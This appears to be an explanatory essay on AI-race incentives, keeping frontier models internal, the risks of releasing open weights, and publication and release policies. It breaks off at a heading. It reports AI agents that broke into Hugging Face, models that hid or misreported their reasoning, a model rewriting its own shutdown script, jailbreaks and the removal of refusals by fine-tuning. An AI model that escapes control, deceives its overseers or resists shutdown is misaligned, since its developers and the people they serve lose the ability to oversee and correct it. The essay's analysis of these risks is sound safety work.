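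Learning that the rivals are far apart has the opposite effect. If the leader could win even after its rival gave up all safety, neither has much reason to take risks. A state that doesn't know how large the gap is may cut safety in case the race is close. The Manhattan Project is a historical example. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

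Public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk in moderately decisive races and raises it in highly decisive ones, averaged over all possible capability gaps. When luck mostly decides the race, the states stay safe whatever they know. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that the more capable competitor always wins, which makes a close race as dangerous as possible. In a plain summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that AI labs regularly published their capabilities while investing in safety, contrary to what that model predicts.

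Today's AI race seems only moderately decisive, because companies copy one another within months. On this model, demonstrations should therefore reduce risk. That could change if recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. Demonstrations would then be more dangerous, but the public would also have a greater need to know about the abilities they revealed.

The model does not cover investment, because each state's capability is fixed from the start. A demonstration therefore can't attract money or point a rival toward a better method, which is what critics of ChatGPT's launch worry about most. The model's prediction that a state far behind will stop taking risks also may not hold for people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe progress and faster, riskier progress, and falling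 behind led them to take more risks, although the risk fell only on the person who took it.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Companies could avoid some of these effects by never releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

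Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't misuse it unless they steal it, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers and have no product launch to match. The company also has more time to find problems before millions of people depend on the model. In the first section's formula, keeping the model internal reduces q, the harm from spread.

Keeping a model internal does much less to slow AI progress, since the company can use it to build the next one. It also doesn't contain every danger. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The break-in clearly contradicts *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of the AI race that assumes internal capabilities create risk only after a delay, when companies deploy them. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe,"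 and OpenAI likewise says that the risks of internal testing grow as models improve.

A company can demonstrate a model's abilities publicly without releasing it. OpenAI did this with its Navier–Stokes proof, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Rivals and investors learn from such results that a company has something powerful, but outside researchers cannot test the model. This can be bad for safety, because the news encourages competition without exposing the model's flaws. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep the model but sell access to some of its abilities through products for business, science and mathematics.

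Complete silence would avoid that signal but make it harder for companies to slow down together. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh use a model to show that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A company has less reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Ding's model suggests that labs could keep some of the benefits of disclosure if they could also report dangers through a confidential channel. Some advanced labs would use it, and rivals would speed up less often after each public warning.

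Any such channel depends on the company noticing the problem and choosing to report it. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, there would have been no outside victim to notice them.

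## How much open-weight release adds to catastrophic risk

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to retrain the model, watch how people use it or delete it, all of which it could still do if it kept the model internal. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer can ask a site such as Hugging Face to stop offering the files, but people can keep passing on the copies they have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer built in. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with every safeguard deliberately removed.

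Closed models have weak safeguards too. Researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro (from Google) and Grok 4.5 (from xAI) with hundreds of "universal jailbreaks," according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These prompts get a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any subject. But xAI and Google can fix the flaws once someone reports them.

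A developer can't withdraw open weights, which is more serious because people often learn to do more with a model after its release. Better agent software or extra training can draw out abilities that the developer never saw in testing. A developer that keeps the weights private can respond by restricting access, but one that releases them has to assess the model correctly beforehand, which includes guessing the effect of tools that don't exist yet.

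### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much open models add to dangers that already exist. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little if anyone can find the same description on the internet. They proposed a six-step assessment of marginal risk and applied it to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software:

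1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
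4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. A closed provider could monitor its users, but it would struggle to tell criminals from security testers.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk.** Defenders can use models too. One team had already used them to make a popular fuzzer test more of a program's code.
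6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders must keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not greatly favor attackers.

They concluded that open models added little risk in this case. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already done clear harm and good defenses seemed hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, six of which left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Those six studies couldn't show on their own that open models increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

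Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only dangers that people have already thought of and has no method for weighing risks against benefits. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, calling them speculative, so their findings don't address the route to extinction that worries many critics of open weights.

### Do the 2024 findings still hold?

The evidence in the fourth step has changed a great deal for vulnerability detection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. For roughly $1,000 per release, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases that needed only one click from the victim.

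This was a test by researchers, so it does not show that criminals are doing the same. But it undermines the assumption that better models will not give attackers a large advantage. Attackers can find a flaw by reading its published fix, and an open model can now do much of the work of exploiting it before users receive the update. Software makers could deliver updates sooner or keep security fixes private until the updates are delivered.

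The assumption that defenders have better tools is still partly true. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with closed American models. One test gives a model real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

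Not all defenders have access to the strongest closed models, though. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable models for this work. A large bank may have a better model than its attackers, while a small hospital has the same model as its attackers or none. The 2024 conclusion that marginal risk is low no longer looks reliable for this threat, though the six steps remain a good way to examine it.

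Marginal risk also has a weakness as a measure, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers, one after another, each release a model 3% more capable than the best open model before it, each can say it added little, but the tenth model is 34% more capable than the original. For this reason, the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers also consider absolute risk.

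### How far behind open models are

If open models are far behind closed ones, defenders have longer to prepare for what open models will be able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed estimate of this gap for cyberattacks in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as breaking encryption or exploiting a website, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

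On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it considers the second result weaker evidence. The networks also lacked defenders who might notice and stop an attack.

| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
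|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

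These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two groups use different tests, and closed models improved unusually fast in between. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. It also says that its July result doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when it was released in August, it would be level with closed models from before that jump.

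The measured gap also depends on the test. A comparison across 17 benchmarks put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but when CAISI gave it a private programming test, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

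Kimi K3 brought the overall gap to wide attention. Moonshot AI unveiled the model on July 16, 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and it finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Just holding them in memory takes about 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each.

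Few people own that much hardware, but a criminal group could rent it or use a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can watch for misuse, which Moonshot cannot do once people have the files. The need for so much hardware also limits misuse only for a time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Even if K3 never runs on a home computer, a smaller model that can do the same work may soon run on one.

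### What a short gap means for defenders

Supporters of open release can argue that a model four months behind the frontier adds little risk because it does little that closed models can't already do. This argument is strongest if closed models are easy to misuse. If their safeguards mostly work, an open model adds risk by giving the same abilities to people whom closed providers would have blocked.

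A short gap also leaves defenders less time. AISI calls the gap "preparation time," because people with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose hospitals need eight months to secure their systems against a new kind of attack that closed models can carry out. They would be ready in time if the gap were ten months, but a four-month gap would leave them exposed for four months.

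A developer can lengthen this period by waiting. Z.ai said on August 14 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. In the hospital example, two more weeks would cut the exposure from four months to three and a half. That would help some hospitals, though anyone could download the weights afterward.

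The gap matters less in biology. If vaccines and other defenses take years, as Amodei argues, neither four months nor ten is enough to prepare. A developer worried about pandemics therefore has to think more about whether to release a dangerous ability at all than about how long to wait.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Developers had often judged the safety of open models only by how frequently they refused dangerous requests. The team assumed an attacker with AI expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They then did this further training themselves on the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters. Their altered versions almost never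 refused, and the team also trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model could give beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

- On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
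- On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.
- On cybersecurity tests, every version scored below o3. None of the models completed a single attack on a simulated network without hints.

The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker privately searching public code might not mind failing that often, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

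On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. But gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on a set of questions that scientists wrote from 52 laboratory procedures not available online. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered versions did not reach the High level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company released the model.

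The study probably underestimated both gpt-oss and its competitors. The researchers used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so a better attacker might have gotten more out of gpt-oss. But they didn't train the other open models this way, and those might also have improved. Leaving them untrained makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so correcting for this would strengthen the case for OpenAI's decision to release it.

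The team also did not test whether gpt-oss could help improve AI systems, which is a more important omission for extinction risk. They thought the model was nowhere near a dangerous level of this ability, which was reasonable in 2025, but a developer couldn't justify skipping this test for a model like Kimi K3.

OpenAI also designed the study, ran it and decided what to do about the results. Özcan and colleagues object that the comparison was with "a moving target" and had no external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable studies. The method was an improvement, but its value depends on other developers using it.

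### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so the evidence comes largely from people who tested the model after its release in June 2026. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

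CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and got a more mixed result. It wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But the model never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack. Those tasks came from a research benchmark and mentioned no criminal purpose. The model's refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose than on the work itself, which may explain why SaferAI saw none. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

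Refusals make misuse harder for someone who downloads a model and simply asks it for help. They do little to stop a skilled attacker who has the weights, and CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss study gives better evidence about skilled attackers because it measured the model's abilities after removing the refusals.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

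Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data would be a more lasting safeguard. In 2025, researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and removing the text did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

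But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that an attacker can't easily look up. For filtering to work, the developer also has to remove nearly all of the relevant text. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model that was trained on all of it.

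Another drawback of filtering is that a vaccine laboratory may need the virology that developers want to keep from everyone else. Training a second frontier model for the laboratory would cost too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a possible solution, which is to add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text then mainly updates the virology module and changes the shared part of the network little. A developer could later delete that module and publish the rest.

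The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. A single training run produced five versions that performed much like five separately filtered models. Further training on harmful data recovered little of the deleted knowledge, but it recovered almost all of it when the team had instead used a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

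Modules may also work better than filtering when data is imperfectly labeled. The researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text, as might happen in a real collection too large to sort. Deleting a module then removed more of the sensitive knowledge than ordinary filtering did, because unlabeled virology text had still mostly changed the virology module.

The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Compared with normal models of the same size, larger models lost more of the deleted subject, which is encouraging, but they still knew more about it than small models did. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text about virology, but did not test whether anyone could use them to make a virus. They also haven't worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions, which any useful assistant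 must do.

Cybersecurity may be especially difficult. A model that is very good at writing and correcting code might work out how to attack software without having read about hacking, and no developer wants to remove the ability to program. Neither method deals with a model's goals. A model that knows nothing about pathogens could still act against its users' wishes, so these safeguards address misuse much more than loss of control.

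### Which harms could lead to extinction

Many harms from open models, such as scams, fake sexual images and disinformation, can ruin lives and damage societies but could not kill everyone. A cyberattack on hospitals or power stations could kill many people and still leave most of humanity alive. Cyberattacks might raise extinction risk indirectly, for example if thieves used an open model to steal the weights of a much more dangerous closed one.

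An engineered pandemic is a more plausible cause of extinction. An open model could give an attacker skills they lack, such as working out why an experiment failed. The attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to spread the pathogen. To cause extinction, the disease would also have to reach almost every isolated community and either kill nearly everyone it infected or leave too few survivors to recover. An attacker might try to overcome this by releasing several diseases at once. No safe experiment can show how likely that is, and the tests of gpt-oss cover only the early part of the process.

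The other serious possibility is that people lose control of AI systems that anyone can copy. Nobody can find and shut down every copy of an open model. Its users can also change its goals, remove its safety training or let it run without supervision, and with enough users, someone probably will. The danger would be greatest with a model that could earn money, obtain computing power and improve itself without human help.

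Current open models probably can't do all of this for long, and defenders would have stronger closed models to use against them. Closed models can also escape control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk that open release adds therefore depends partly on whether the leading companies keep control of their own systems. If they lose control of a much more capable system, the disaster may come before any open model catches up. Open copies run by less careful people make up a larger share of the remaining danger if the companies manage their systems safely.

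The extinction probability q that wider possession adds is probably small for a model well behind the frontier, though nobody has a good estimate of it. It could be large if a developer released a model that could improve itself or greatly help someone design a pandemic.

### Do open weights speed up AI?

Open weights could speed up AI progress in several ways, even if nobody misuses them. The clearest evidence is that developers build on one another's releases. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes how Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a method from DeepSeek that saves computing power on long texts by processing only the most relevant parts. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three of its training tools (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

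A company could publish a method, a report and training tools while keeping the model closed. Releasing the weights also lets others adapt or distill the model, although developers can distill closed models too. Graphistry's researchers, for example, suggested that Z.ai had improperly distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

Helping followers catch up brings dangerous capabilities forward if a follower overtakes the leaders or discovers something they can use. Catching up alone does not, because the leaders reach those capabilities first. How much such help has sped up the frontier is unknown.

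Outside researchers also benefit from open weights, including those who work on safety. Kapoor and colleagues say that several kinds of interpretability, security and safety research require the weights. Providers of closed models also retire them regularly, which can make experiments impossible to repeat. AISI's model transparency team uses open weights in some of its work.

These benefits are real, but they don't always require the most capable models. Research on data filtering and removable modules used small models that the researchers trained themselves. A developer could support a lot of safety research by releasing models well behind the frontier, along with their training data. Many studies need that data, and most open-weight developers keep it private. Strong open models are harder to replace for studying behavior that appears only in the most capable systems, unless closed companies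 give outsiders similar access.

Open models also put commercial pressure on the leading AI companies. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When Kimi K3 appeared, Fortune reported that businesses were increasingly questioning what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% that Friday, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, though technology shares were already falling.

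Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that high demand for K3 left Moonshot short of computing power, and that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days. Publishing the weights let other companies host K3, so Moonshot's chip shortage no longer limited how widely people could use the model or how much it competed with American models.

This pressure could speed up AI progress or slow it down. Leading companies may release models sooner to keep their customers, as Altman promised to do after DeepSeek's R1. But they may also earn less and so have less to spend on chips and research, as CSET described. A one-day fall in share prices can't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would need to compare the leaders' research spending and release dates with what they would have been without open competitors, but the companies keep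 most of the relevant plans private.

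## How researchers, companies and governments can draw the line

Researchers must decide what to publish, and companies must decide which models to release, before anyone can measure the effects. Several people have proposed rules for deciding with the information available at the time.

### A test for dangerous results

One alignment researcher argued that people should call a result too dangerous to share only if they have strong evidence that:

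1. it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
2. it works at scale on real machine learning systems;
3. the field doesn't already know about it;
4. it has no safety use, so publishing it would help only capabilities.

DeepMind's Chinchilla result would probably have met all four conditions in March 2022. RLHF would have failed the last one, because Christiano developed it as a step toward supervising AI. Most interpretability papers would fail it too, so the test permits publishing much of what Leake wants to keep private.

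The transformer is a harder case because in June 2017 nobody had trained one large enough to show how much it mattered. Its designers could have applied the test honestly and still published it.

Another alignment researcher objected to the scale condition for a similar reason, using the example of a world that has airplanes but no rockets. Early rockets don't fly because nobody has invented rocket fuel, so anyone comparing them with airplanes would see no progress. If powerful AI needs a new approach, research toward it may look just as unimpressive. The researcher worries most about theoretical neuroscience. A model of one small part of the brain does little by itself, but a full understanding of the brain would show people how to build powerful AI.

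The critic also thought the danger depends on who says something, to whom and how. People often guess what the next big idea in AI will be, and others usually ignore them, even when they are right. The same guess could redirect the field if a prominent scientist made it in a keynote speech, or if it came with code that anyone could run. A researcher can therefore reduce the harm without staying silent, for instance by describing a result but keeping the code private.

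The critic would ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish an idea before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, rather than whether the idea has any safety use. If they are, a safety researcher can often work on something else until they do, which also avoids wasted effort if the idea is wrong. Waiting helps most with ideas that others would take years to find, because going first does little harm when others are only weeks from publishing.

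### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Researchers may also be wrong about whether their work helps safety. Richard Ren and colleagues studied one source of confusion in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of language models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, then combined each model's results into one capabilities score:

cᵢ = w₁bᵢ₁ + w₂bᵢ₂ + … + wₙbᵢₙ

Here bᵢⱼ is model i's standardized result on test j. Principal component analysis sets the weights w so that the combined score c captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. The researchers then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on c.

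On many safety benchmarks, models ranked in much the same order as they did on general capability. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

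Whether a single property correlates with capability can depend on how it is measured. For example, a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, also improves when the model is right more often, and it correlated closely with capability. A measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy did not correlate closely with capability.

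Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers choose goals that measurements show to be distinct from general capability. This is good advice for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't settle what to publish. A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability means that capable models score well on the benchmark. It is little evidence about whether a new way of raising the score makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't prove a method harmless either. To test a particular method, a researcher could train two models with the same compute, one with the method and one without, and compare them on both the safety benchmark and tests of general capability. If the method raises general capability a lot, the researcher has a capabilities result, whatever the purpose of the work.

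### Respecting other people's worries

A researcher may hear an idea from a colleague who considers it dangerous and think the worry is absurd. This happens easily because alignment researchers disagree so much about how AI works. The correct theory probably looks wrong to most people, so if everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, either some dangerous ideas will get out or people will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't share their views.

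Suppose someone tells you an idea they consider dangerous. One proposed rule is to keep it private even if you disagree about the danger, unless you already knew it or later discover it through your own work. Without this exception, a stranger could forbid you to mention something as ordinary as birds by calling it dangerous. The rule lets people tell you a secret without making you more likely to spread it.

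One weakness of the rule is that a hint can steer someone's research until they "discover" the idea and feel free to publish it. They may also use the idea to speed up their own AI work without telling anyone. A commenter suggested that the obligation should last only as long as the head start the secret gave you. If you would have found the idea yourself a week later, you would keep quiet for a week. This is fairer in principle, but few people can estimate the delay honestly.

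### Private research groups

As companies publish less, independent safety researchers may study outdated models or repeat work a lab has already done in secret. One proposal would let them join a lab's private discussions without becoming employees. They would sign agreements not to reveal what they learned, publish without permission or work for competitors. The lab would pay for legal and computing support but not salaries, and would not direct their research.

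Few people may want this arrangement. Academics and doctoral students need to publish, which leaves mainly independent researchers. The person who proposed an earlier version also admitted that it had not solved the problems of anyone he had contacted. A group shared by several labs would offer members more, and the labs could agree on common rules for handling dangerous ideas. But a larger group is more likely to leak. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking something in a year, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance.

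### GPT-2 and staged release

Companies can also release a model in steps. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

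The nine months gave OpenAI and its partners time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. But OpenAI did not fully control the schedule, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 also turned out to be much less dangerous than some people had feared, so its release is weak evidence of how well staging would work for a dangerous model. Each stage of a release is useful only if the developer would stop when it found a problem.

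### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. The company still intends to release open weights, but its most capable models will have to meet extra conditions. Approval to offer a model through its website or API no longer counts as approval to publish the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

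The company will assess each model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, it will compare the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety evaluation |
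| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in phases |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

A red line is a level of danger that the company will not accept. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that each area has its own tier, so a model with average overall scores can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

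DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters don't come with the weights. In a recent evaluation by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters, compared with 12% with them. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, according to Cheng (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

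Zhao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the policy's definition of loss of control includes self-copying, self-improvement, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI systems. The policy therefore addresses extinction risk more directly than Kapoor and colleagues' framework, which left out AI takeover. But its tiers govern only releases, so they would not limit how a company uses its own unreleased models.

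Outsiders will find it hard to check how strict DeepSeek is. The company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of a model's safety margin. It does promise to publish a model card with each release, summarizing the test results and explaining the decision. Outside researchers can repeat some of those tests once they have the weights, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

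### Access between open and closed

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a model's openness depend on how well its developer has shown it to be safe. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as approved scientists get medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can use a model but not copy its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

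Controlled downloads have a poor record. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A sandbox is safer because the developer keeps the weights, but it has to give researchers enough access to study the model's internal workings. The developer can also shut the sandbox down, which would end any research that depended on it.

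Companies already provide access to closed models in stages. Anthropic first offered its Mythos cybersecurity model to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) that the US government had begun to decide who could join. Staged access does not prevent power from becoming concentrated, and it may give the government more of that power.

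### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act lets a developer of a general-purpose model skip some of the required technical documentation if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source license. The developer must still summarize its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A license that limits commercial use, like the one for Muse Spark Open, probably wouldn't qualify.

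The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, whether the weights are open or closed. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but that cannot erase copies people have already downloaded.

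A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with the Act. Open-weight developers can't easily monitor misuse after release, so the code encourages them to concentrate on adding safeguards beforehand and warning the companies that build on their models, according to Özcan and colleagues. Mistral reportedly committed to the code in 2025 but came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which suggests that signing a code is weak evidence of good practice.

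### China's signals

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that officials evidently considered the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since they allowed it. President Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July but also called for controllability and better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these aims. He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors online life closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

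*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support for tiered rules. At a meeting convened by China's highest court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers would only have to register ordinary open technology with the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not open the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Taken literally, the part about security flaws might cover almost any strong coding model.

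None of this is law yet, but the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. China also has strong reasons to keep releasing these models openly. Developers around the world improve them, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, since few people can run such large models at a dangerous scale. Size will limit misuse less as smaller models become as capable.

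### What American export controls can reach

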